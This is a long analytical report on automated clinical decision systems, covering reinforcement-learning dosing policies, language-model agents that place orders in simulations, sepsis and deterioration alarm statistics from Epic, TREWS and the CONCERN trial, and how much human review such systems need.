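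The sepsis researchers had argued over the same choice. Jeter's group wanted more weight on short-term goals such as blood pressure, while Komorowski and colleagues defended rewarding 90-day survival because treatments that improve short-term readings have sometimes worsened survival. But it is hard to tell which dose helped from one outcome at the end of dozens of hours of treatment.

### How the time step changes a policy

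Medical staff take readings and change doses at irregular times, but most researchers average the data into equal blocks of time before training a model. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) found that this averaging can reverse cause and effect in the data.

Suppose a patient's blood sugar averages 130 milligrams per decilitre during the morning. At 1 pm it reaches 240, and 14 minutes later a nurse increases the insulin. By 3 pm it has fallen to 160. Researchers who divide patient records into four-hour blocks often pair the dose in each block with the readings from the block before, so that they don't mistake a dose's effects for its cause. In the training data, the nurse therefore seems to increase insulin in response to an average of 130, and blood sugar then seems to rise to an average of 200. A computer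 could learn that insulin raises blood sugar.

In real records from 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, the researchers paired each high or low reading with the dose change that followed it. When the records were divided into blocks of one to four hours, the reading and the dose change fell in the same block in more than 70% of pairs, which reversed their order. Averaging the readings within each block also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

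To see whether this matters, the researchers trained three algorithms on data from simulated people with type 1 diabetes and ran the learned policies in the simulator. When the training data was grouped into four-hour blocks, all three policies did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and scored up to 60% lower than policies trained on data with the original timing. Off-policy evaluation on the blocked data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, but its predictions were reasonably accurate on data with the original timing.

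The effect may be larger or smaller in a hospital, because the simulated clinician acted at random intervals, whereas a nurse checks more often when a patient looks unwell. Still, four hours is a long time for a vasopressor. It is 100 half-lives of norepinephrine, and the AI Clinician's developers call the interval "quite coarse".

Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies of healthcare policies learned from records. Forty-three put their data into regular time steps, and 45 evaluated their policies only on past records. Three ran a trial on people, and none of those trials involved an intensive care infusion.

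### What engineers can verify

Engineers can predict how a PID controller will behave, and staff can compare the pressure with the target during treatment. Neither check shows that the target is right, but that judgment stays with the doctor who set it.

The AI Clinician's recommendations would fit in a table of 750 rows, and a doctor could read them all. But there is no formula for checking whether the dose in a given row is the best one, and the answer depends on whether all the patients sorted into that row need the same treatment. The sedation policies are harder to inspect because they are neural networks whose recommendations depend on the patient's whole history.

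Mistakes are also harder to spot at the bedside when a dosing policy is optimized for 90-day survival rather than a target blood pressure. If a controller is set to hold mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg and the reading is 50, staff can see that something is wrong. Under a policy optimized for survival, the same reading might be a mistake or intended, and nobody will know which until long after it is too late to intervene.

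Engineers can set a fixed limit on a learned policy, such as a maximum dose or rate of change, and verify that the software always obeys it. This would prevent a tenfold overdose but not a dose that is within the limit and still wrong for the patient. Retraining can change many recommendations at once, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

### Language-model agents that place orders

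Language-model agents can handle a far wider range of tasks than a dosing policy. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that questions emergency patients, orders tests, makes diagnoses and prescribes treatment. The researchers tested it on 574 past cases in a simulated record system, with another language model playing the patient, so none of its drug orders reached a real patient. On a subset of 311 cases, MIRA made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced doctors using the same interface.

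Most other tests have been similar. *MedAgentBench* (2025) gives agents 300 tasks in a virtual record system, including ordering drugs. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapts MIRA to run on a hospital's own computers and again tests it on past cases, without connecting it to a record system. In *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*, Halamka and Cerrato note that most studies of such agents have not involved actual patients, and warn that an agent turns a language model's mistakes into actions.

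The agent closest to continuous care is ICUGuardian, which reassesses the patient every hour, raises alerts and answers doctors' questions, but gives no treatment. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested it by replaying 317.5 patient-days of old records.

None of these agents has controlled an infusion. MIRA's 11 tools cover tasks such as tests, prescriptions, procedures and admission, but none sends a rate to a pump. MIRA writes orders such as 1 gram of an antibiotic every 24 hours. In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse could catch a mistake in such an order before the first dose. Ferber and colleagues expect early use to involve narrow tasks with explicit physician review, which corresponds to step 3 on the scale of automation.

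Some researchers are trying to make agents easier to check. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gives a probability for every option. Fixed rules then choose the action, such as ordering a test if the probability that it is needed reaches 0.5. A reviewer can remove one result, run the case again and see whether the decision changes. In 546 past emergency admissions, the agent was right 86.5% of the time, and a full work-up took about 2 seconds, compared with more than 90 seconds for versions of MIRA. In four cases it was confident but wrong, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. This kind of audit can show which evidence led to a decision, but checking whether the decision was right still requires a doctor or a known outcome.

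### Dosing errors by language models

The MIRA study has the most detailed recent figures. A physician who did not know whether MIRA or a human doctor had written the orders checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients. The numeric dose was correct in 97.6% of them (11 were wrong), and the route, such as by mouth or into a vein, was correct in 97% (15 were wrong). If the 11 wrong doses were all for different patients, about one patient in five was prescribed a wrong dose.

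The same study found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or unsafe opioid orders in the 56 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate of any one of these could still be as high as about 1 in 19. The check found three duplicated treatments, including an injection of insulin and glucose for high potassium. The physician considered all three reasonable but thought the instructions could have been clearer. MIRA's planning tool used o1-preview, a model from 2024, so an agent built on a current model might well do better.

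Other evidence is less useful for judging infusions. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for questions about over-the-counter medicines. Nature Asia reports that AMIE, a conversational system from Google, outperformed physicians on difficult medication questions, though its developers say it needs more work before clinical use. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company Doximity found frequent errors in general-purpose models. Doximity was promoting its own dose-checking tool, which did better in the company's test.

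Even a low error rate per order could be far too high for titration. If 2.4% of the rate changes made by Joosten and colleagues' norepinephrine controller had been wrong, it would have made a mistake about every 14 minutes. Many would have been small, and the next reading would have prompted a correction. But a prescribing test cannot measure how large such mistakes would be or whether an agent would correct them in time, because each order is scored once and the agent never sees how the patient responds.

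## How deterioration systems raise alarms and what follows

According to Epic, 731 US hospitals were using its second sepsis model in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Any harm from such software comes through what staff do, or fail to do, after looking at the screen.

### From a chart entry to a treatment

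Suppose the patient recovering from bowel surgery has moved from intensive care to an ordinary ward. The join in her bowel starts to leak and causes an infection. At 2 pm a nurse records a fast pulse. At 2:40 the laboratory posts an abnormal blood count. At its next update, the software raises her risk score from 20 to 38 out of 100. Her hospital has set the alarm threshold at 35, so a flag appears beside her name.

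A nurse sees the flag at 3:15, examines the patient and phones a doctor, who orders blood cultures and an antibiotic. The patient gets the first dose at 4:30. The doctor could also have called a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to patients on ordinary wards) or moved her back to intensive care. The software does its calculation in seconds, but it cannot use her pulse until somebody charts it. Nearly all of the two and a half hours goes on recording her pulse, noticing the flag, deciding what to do and preparing the drug.

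The simplest deterioration systems use fixed rules. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital whose old sepsis alert appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ failure. Machine-learning models use more of the patient's record, including laboratory tests and other illnesses, according to *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020). Epic's second sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Bayesian Health sells. It uses 115 items and updates within an hour of new data, according to its FDA summary.

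Hospitals also choose who receives the alarm. With COMPOSER, a sepsis model used in emergency departments, nurses saw the alert first and decided whether to notify a doctor. They forwarded about 55% of alerts, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Hospitals usually set the threshold too. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation picks the score at which its alerts appear, so the same model can alert more often in one hospital than in another.

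### Alarm arithmetic

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves alone. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that turn out to be true, depends on all of these:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

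If 30 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 24 of them and misses 6. It also flags 10% of the other 970 patients, or 97 people. Staff receive 121 alarms, of which 24 are true.

| Per 1,000 patients | With sepsis | True alarms | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 3%, sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 30 | 24 | 6 | 97 | 20% |
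| Higher threshold: sensitivity 60%, specificity 95% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 49 | 27% |
| Original threshold, prevalence 10% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |

The higher threshold halves the false alarms and doubles the missed cases. The PPV more than doubles from the first row to the last because the patients are sicker, with no improvement in the software. A PPV measured in an intensive care unit is therefore a poor guide to the PPV on a general ward.

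The same trade-off appears in real data on Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from a study of seven hospitals. At a threshold of 41, the index caught half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alarms were true. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the share of true alarms to 14%, but the index then caught only a quarter of the patients who deteriorated.

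### Epic's two sepsis models

The 2021 University of Michigan study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's first sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

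At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alarms in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Many of the patients it flagged were already being treated. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alarm might have brought forward.

Those results come from a model that Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, after each one had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new model outperformed the old one at every site.

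To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases. The table scales their results to 1,000 patients per site. The PPVs are as reported and differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded counts.

| Health system | Threshold | With sepsis | True alarms | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 13% |
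| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 | 20% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could easily miss far more patients than it expected. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, 0.92, but a lower PPV than Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

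These figures count each patient once. A system that recalculates every 15 minutes can also be judged on whether sepsis soon follows each score, and it performs much worse by that measure. For sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each true one. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours would mean far fewer alarms, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises the field for often reporting only per-patient results.

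The test also left out some of the most urgent cases, in which the model would have been of little use. Epic advises against relying on the score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site that met the definition within that hour and without a blood count.

The 2026 meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The combined AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals, and 0.79 for the deterioration index, close to Epic's own figure. In a reply quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models and pointed to the validation by Wong and colleagues. That objection is fair for sepsis. Other learned models have had higher AUROCs,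 including Duke University's Sepsis Watch, which scored between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*).

A high AUROC does not show that patients benefit. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and few other researchers have. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of emergency care, only three of 11 studies looked at clinical outcomes. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% when they did not.

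### TREWS and the 18% figure

A 2022 study of TREWS in *Nature Medicine* covered 764,707 patient encounters at five hospitals, 17,538 of them with sepsis. According to Bayesian Health's summary of the study, sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians act on the alerts in time, which in the study meant confirming an alert within three hours.

The study compared patients flagged by TREWS according to how quickly staff responded. It did not compare them with patients at hospitals without TREWS. Response speed was not randomized, so the patients who got quick responses may have had better prospects anyway.

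An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 patients have textbook sepsis, and 10% of them die. Another 100 have a confusing illness that turns out to be sepsis, and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80 of the textbook alerts and 40 of the confusing ones. If prompt confirmation had no effect on any patient's risk of death, 16 of the 120 promptly confirmed patients would die (13.3%), and so would 14 of the other 80 (17.5%). The death rate would still be 24% lower among the promptly confirmed patients.

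The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, which removes some of this confounding but not the part caused by unrecorded facts, such as how busy the ward was that night. Doctors may also respond fastest to the patients closest to death, which would bias the estimate in the other direction. Earlier treatment of sepsis probably saves lives, so some benefit is plausible, but 18% is not a reliable estimate of its size.

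The FDA cleared TREWS, a sepsis monitor, on 30 April 2026. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, this type of clearance means the agency found the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That earlier product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, also uses machine learning, so "first AI-based" in CIDRAP's headline is too broad. The narrower claim by TREWS's maker about continuous monitoring fits the FDA summary, in which ImmunoScore makes a single prediction for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture.

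The FDA summary describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, in which doctors reviewed every case that might have been sepsis. TREWS flagged 185 of the 233 sepsis cases within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4%, and did not flag 89.5% of the patients without sepsis, which is its specificity. Before the test, the company had required the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 80% for both figures. Specificity met that standard, but sensitivity did not, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA cleared the software based on the evidence as a whole, including how often individual flags were correct.

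Of 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were true. TREWS correctly flagged 185 patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged 784 without it, so roughly one flagged patient in five had the condition. Bayesian Health's announcement cites a more favorable figure from the 2022 study, in which physicians confirmed one case in three. These figures measure different things, but a hospital planning staff time should use the 11.7% rate, because staff have to review every flag.

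### The CONCERN trial

The best evidence that a deterioration system can save lives comes from CONCERN, which bases its score on how nurses chart. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more notes. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires them every six. Another nurse might withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually slow. Every hour, the software turns such patterns from the past 24 hours into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, without interrupting anyone.

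Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 units in four US hospitals so that only staff on 37 of them saw the CONCERN icon. Neither group changed its policies for responding to a deteriorating patient. The analysis covered a total of 60,893 encounters, from one year at each of two health systems.

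| Outcome | With CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk (22.2% to 46.8%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk (0.7% to 13.9%) |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk (9.3% to 42.6%) |

Rates of cardiac arrest and readmission did not differ significantly. Patients on CONCERN units also had shorter stays. Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% reduction, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and their average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both correspond to 8.6%.

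Randomisation makes this much stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison. The effect on deaths is too large to put down to chance, but it is small in absolute terms because few of these patients died. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% with usual care, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. Those rates are unadjusted, and the usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units, against 9 in the other group. Using the adjusted ratio, the figure is closer to one in 330.

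The result for deaths is harder to interpret because the researchers followed each patient only until the first serious event. A patient who was moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there was counted as a transfer, not a death. If CONCERN led staff to transfer dying patients sooner, recorded deaths would fall even if nobody lived longer.

The adjusted ratios suggest about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers in the CONCERN group than expected under usual care. Relabelling could explain part of the gap in deaths but is unlikely to explain all of it. Nearly all the extra transferred patients would have had to die, and many patients survive intensive care.

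The trial also excluded patients who received orders for comfort care or against resuscitation before any serious event. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such orders earlier with a very ill patient. The trial would then exclude that patient, and their likely death, from the CONCERN group while keeping a similar patient on a usual-care unit. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Counting every death in hospital, whatever came before it, would settle both this doubt and the one about transfers.

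### Can an alarm be irreversible?

The treatment that follows an alarm can be irreversible, and so can a delay in treatment, but the alarm itself is not.

In the 1,000-patient example, the software gives no warning for 6 of the 30 patients with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is late. After a miss, the score may still cross the threshold 15 minutes later, and staff may notice the illness themselves. When Epic's second model did detect sepsis, its median lead over clinicians was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, depending on the site, and a patient whom the software never flags loses that much warning.

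When a deterioration system fails to warn staff about a patient, the patient is worse off than in a hospital with no system only if the missing alert changed what staff did. A nurse who would have worried about a fast pulse, for example, might feel reassured because the system raised no alert. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. If the nurse was going to check the patient anyway, the software has failed to help but has done no harm.

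A false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests, unneeded antibiotics and avoidable intensive care stays, according to Patel and colleagues. They also list alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms because so many are false. Most unneeded treatment does no lasting damage, but one dose of an antibiotic, though safe for most people, can cause a life-threatening allergic reaction within minutes. Intravenous fluid is dangerous for someone whose kidneys or heart cannot cope with it, as the nurse Adam Hart recognised when a sepsis flag led to an order for fluids.

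Suppose staff respond to a tenth of the 97 false alarms by giving a large volume of fluid, and that fluid is dangerous for one in 20 of those patients. About one patient in every 2,000 would be at risk of serious harm from a false alarm. The benefit might outweigh this risk if early treatment helps enough of the 24 patients with true alarms. The risk depends as much on the hospital's protocol as on the software, since requiring a nurse to check for kidney failure before giving the fluid would remove most of it.

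A patient sent to intensive care by an alarm needs a bed and a nurse. If the unit is full, another patient has to wait or leave early. The adjusted ratio from the CONCERN trial implies about three extra transfers per 1,000 encounters, which is easy to accommodate with spare beds and harder without them. Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial enthusiastically, advised hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

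Harm to displaced patients is hard to study because the software never flagged them. Displacement could also have distorted the trial. Units with and without CONCERN were in the same hospitals, so their patients may have competed for the same intensive care beds. If the icon helped patients in CONCERN units get beds sooner, patients in the other units may have waited longer. Deaths among those who waited would have made CONCERN look more effective than it would be if every ward had it. Rossetti and colleagues interpret the extra transfers more favourably, as a sign that staff acted while treatment could still change the outcome, and both explanations could be true.

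On all of these routes, people carry out the irreversible step, and they usually have longer to reconsider than they would with a faulty vasopressor pump. In the ward example, more than an hour passed between the flag and the first dose. The claim that deterioration systems act irreversibly is therefore too strong, but it becomes more accurate as a hospital removes the decisions between the flag and the treatment, as the fluid protocol at Hart's hospital nearly did.

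None of the deterioration systems covered here orders a treatment by itself. According to the FDA summary for TREWS, staff should not use the flag as the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis, and the software does not control any life-supporting device. CONCERN changes the colour of an icon. COMPOSER's alerts went to a nurse, who could decide not to pass them on. However, hospitals configure their own record systems, and a hospital could link a score to an automatic order without publishing anything about it.

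Software came closer to directing staff in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, which covered 571 patients on eight wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. An algorithm sent alerts straight to the rapid response team, without needing approval from anyone on the ward. Responding to them took up time that the team might have needed for other patients. Almost the same proportion of patients moved to intensive care with the alerts (17.8%) as without them (18.2%), so there is no sign that alerting the team directly caused a rush of transfers.

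### How alarms change the records

Once a deterioration system is in use, its alarms affect how staff treat patients and therefore what the records contain. A later model trained on those records learns partly from the effects of those alarms.

Hospital records can misclassify alarms because treatment works. If a true alarm leads to prompt antibiotics and the patient never becomes ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis, the alarm will look false in the records. The way researchers define sepsis can also cause errors. The definition Wong and colleagues used requires signs of organ failure, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ failure has another cause, the records will count a false alarm as a true one.

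The table again covers the system that raises 121 alarms for 1,000 patients. It shows the results if early treatment prevents 12 cases of sepsis, if alarms lead to 12 false diagnoses, or if both happen.

| What the alarms do | Recorded sepsis cases | Flagged cases | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 30 | 24 | 80% | 20% |
| Prevent 12 cases | 18 | 12 | 67% | 10% |
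| Add 12 false diagnoses | 42 | 36 | 86% | 30% |
| Both | 30 | 24 | 80% | 20% |

The system appears to perform worst when its alarms prevent illness and best when they cause misdiagnosis. Retraining it on records like those in the second row would be risky because they would include many patients with a fast pulse and an abnormal blood count who turned out fine, without showing that an alarm was the reason. The system could learn to give such patients low scores and stop raising the alarms that had protected them.

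Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their accuracy figures. They were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis was no more or less common after the new model arrived. This check is incomplete because prevented cases and false diagnoses can cancel out, as the last row of the table shows, but it still has some value because an exact balance would be a coincidence. They also argue that the hospitals had merely replaced one sepsis alert with another. That makes a sudden change less likely, but it also means that the old model's alarms had already influenced the records they used for comparison.

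Doctors' suspicions can get into a model in the same way. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, and NHLBI, a US government research institute, notes that the company had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics would therefore raise the patient's score. Much of the model's apparent skill came from detecting that a doctor was already worried. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that its success rate fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

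CONCERN is designed to use nurses' worry as a signal, which makes it vulnerable to a feedback loop. If a red icon leads nurses to check a patient more often, the extra checks could keep the icon red. Rossetti's team foresaw that charting might change in response to the score and originally planned to release an updated model every three months. After an interim analysis at the first site, they decided no update was necessary and used one version throughout.

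The cleanest remedy is to hide the score from the staff treating some patients. CONCERN's usual-care units did this for a year, so their records show what happens without the icon. Hiding the score is harder once a system is established. Ideally, Wong and colleagues would have run both of Epic's models silently and compared their predictions with what happened, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

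## How much human review is enough

A person can check hospital software before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. Whether the check protects the patient depends on how many decisions the person must review and how quickly a wrong one does harm.

### The time it takes to approve every dose

A controller that adjusts a vasopressor every 30 seconds makes 960 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If somebody has to approve each one, then

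reviewers needed per patient = time per review ÷ time between decisions

Two experiments suggest how long a careful review takes. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors read cases on a computer and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor in about 80 seconds per case. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a case took an average of 5.4 minutes in a simulated hospital room, where doctors could also examine a mannequin and read a paper chart.

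| Type of review | Time per decision | Time for 960 decisions | Reviewers per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at the new rate (assumed) | 5 seconds | 1 hour 20 minutes | 0.17 |
| Reading the case on a screen | 80 seconds | 21 hours 20 minutes | 2.7 |
| Assessing the patient in the room | 5.4 minutes | 86 hours 24 minutes | 10.8 |

The doctors in both experiments were choosing doses for patients they had never seen, so a nurse who knows the patient could approve a small change faster. But in five seconds a reviewer can do little more than notice an absurd rate, and a fixed limit in the software would catch the same error without 960 interruptions.

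Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem, because approval also delays treatment. If each approval takes the two minutes or more that clinicians typically need to respond to low blood pressure, the controller will have calculated at least four newer rates before anyone accepts the first. The patient then either gets a dose based on an outdated reading, which can make the pressure overshoot, or waits for a new request that will be just as outdated by the time someone approves it.

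Approval becomes feasible when decisions are less frequent. The controller in the septic shock trial changed the norepinephrine rate every seven minutes, or about 69 times in a shift. At 80 seconds each, reviewing every change would take just over 90 minutes per patient. Even so, the researchers required approval only for repeated large changes at high doses.

### Four places for review

Staff can approve each action, set the target and limits beforehand, watch the system and stop it if needed, or audit its records later.

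| Place of review | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Does it act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the target and limits | Extreme doses and sudden jumps | Wrong doses within the limits | Yes, because the software enforces the limits at once |
| Approving each action | A dose that does not suit this patient | False readings that the reviewer also trusts | Yes, but the patient has to wait |
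| Watching, with power to stop | Harmful trends, lost signals | Errors that leave the display looking normal | Only if staff respond within the time left to intervene |
| Auditing afterwards | Flaws that recur across patients | Errors that leave no trace in the record | Usually too late for this patient, but not for later ones |

Ordinary infusion pumps already have limits of this kind. Waterson and Bedner (2019), in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, analysed the logs of 1,183 pumps made by their employer, BD. The pumps hold a library of drugs with a normal dose range for each. If a nurse enters a rate outside a "soft" limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. The nurse cannot override a "hard" limit and has to enter a safer rate. But staff started only 67% of infusions from the library, so the other third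 ran without these limits.

For norepinephrine, dose limits provide most of the protection. Having a clinician approve every change is impractical, and an audit comes too late. As the earlier example showed, a clinician watching the display can catch a tenfold overdose in time if an arterial catheter measures blood pressure, but perhaps not if an arm cuff does. Watching does little against a misplaced pressure sensor, because the display still looks normal.

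**Insulin** allows more time for a person to approve each dose change. If the controller changes the rate once an hour, spending 80 seconds carefully reviewing each change takes about 11 minutes per shift. Monitoring the patient's blood sugar is less reliable, because hourly tests can reveal an overdose too late. But because insulin acts slowly, an audit of the pump's log can still protect the patient being treated if it runs every few minutes rather than monthly.

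When a clot-dissolving drug is given as a single injection, only review before the injection can prevent the harm. Staff have just one decision to check, so they have time for even a five-minute review, but a patient whose clot is blocking an artery in the brain loses tissue during the check. The software could prepare the dose and wait for a person to confirm it.

Hospitals often ask two people to check dangerous drugs, but the evidence that this helps is weak. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers miss fewer errors than one. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, only 55% of hospital staff noticed that the patient had a documented allergy, and the median participant carried out one of the seven steps in the double-check. *Medication errors during simulated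 paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 drug errors that nurses could still have intercepted at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. Resuscitation is unusually frantic, and the 29 may leave out errors that the nurses corrected, so this isn't a general failure rate for double-checking, but it does show that a second check can add very little.

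A sepsis alarm already involves human approval, because a nurse and usually a doctor review it before treatment. They often have an hour or more, and the hospital can add further checks to its protocol beforehand. But staff attention runs short. In Scientific American, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

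### Intensive care doctors and unsafe doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether doctors would stop a dangerous automatic infusion. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six simulated patients with sepsis and wrote down doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed doses that the doctors believed came from an AI system. The researchers had invented these doses and made them dangerous for two of the six patients, for example by sharply raising the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors could revise their own doses, and then said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

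The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe doses, but that includes doctors who let the dose go ahead and asked for a senior opinion. The 29% excludes such requests, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

The doctors worked in better conditions than on most wards, with no other patients, no time pressure and about seven minutes set aside per case. The unsafe doses were extreme, and a third of all the recommendations were unsafe. Real errors would be much rarer, and people generally find rare errors harder to spot.

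Even if doctors did just as well on a real ward, most of their interventions would be unnecessary if only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe. Out of 10,000 recommendations, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones, miss 17, and stop 2,871 safe ones, which is about 35 unnecessary stops for every useful one. Some of those "safe" doses may have been poor choices, since experts disagree about sepsis treatment. But if the system does dose better than a doctor, stopping it 29% of the time would lose much of the benefit.

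Colleagues can also talk a doctor out of a correct decision. In one of the two unsafe cases each doctor faced, an actor playing the bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, dropped their decision to stop the unsafe dose. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so a junior doctor's review may be much less useful at night if no senior doctor is available.

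Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Nagendran and colleagues found that these doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen about 37% more often when the dose was unsafe, but almost all of the increase was on the dose itself. They did not look clearly more often at the four explanations beside it, which software designers often hope will help reviewers recognise a bad recommendation, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not go back to the chart or the monitor to investigate unsafe doses. The doctors still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness.

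The larger experiment, with 86 doctors, supports the same conclusion. Seeing the AI's suggestion shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour. With an explanation added, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour, which was not a clear difference. The explanations only ranked the patient data that had most influenced the suggestion, and some doctors found the rankings medically implausible. Better explanations might help, but a hospital shouldn't count an explanation as a safeguard just because the system provides one.

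### Automation bias

Other experiments have found much worse supervision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

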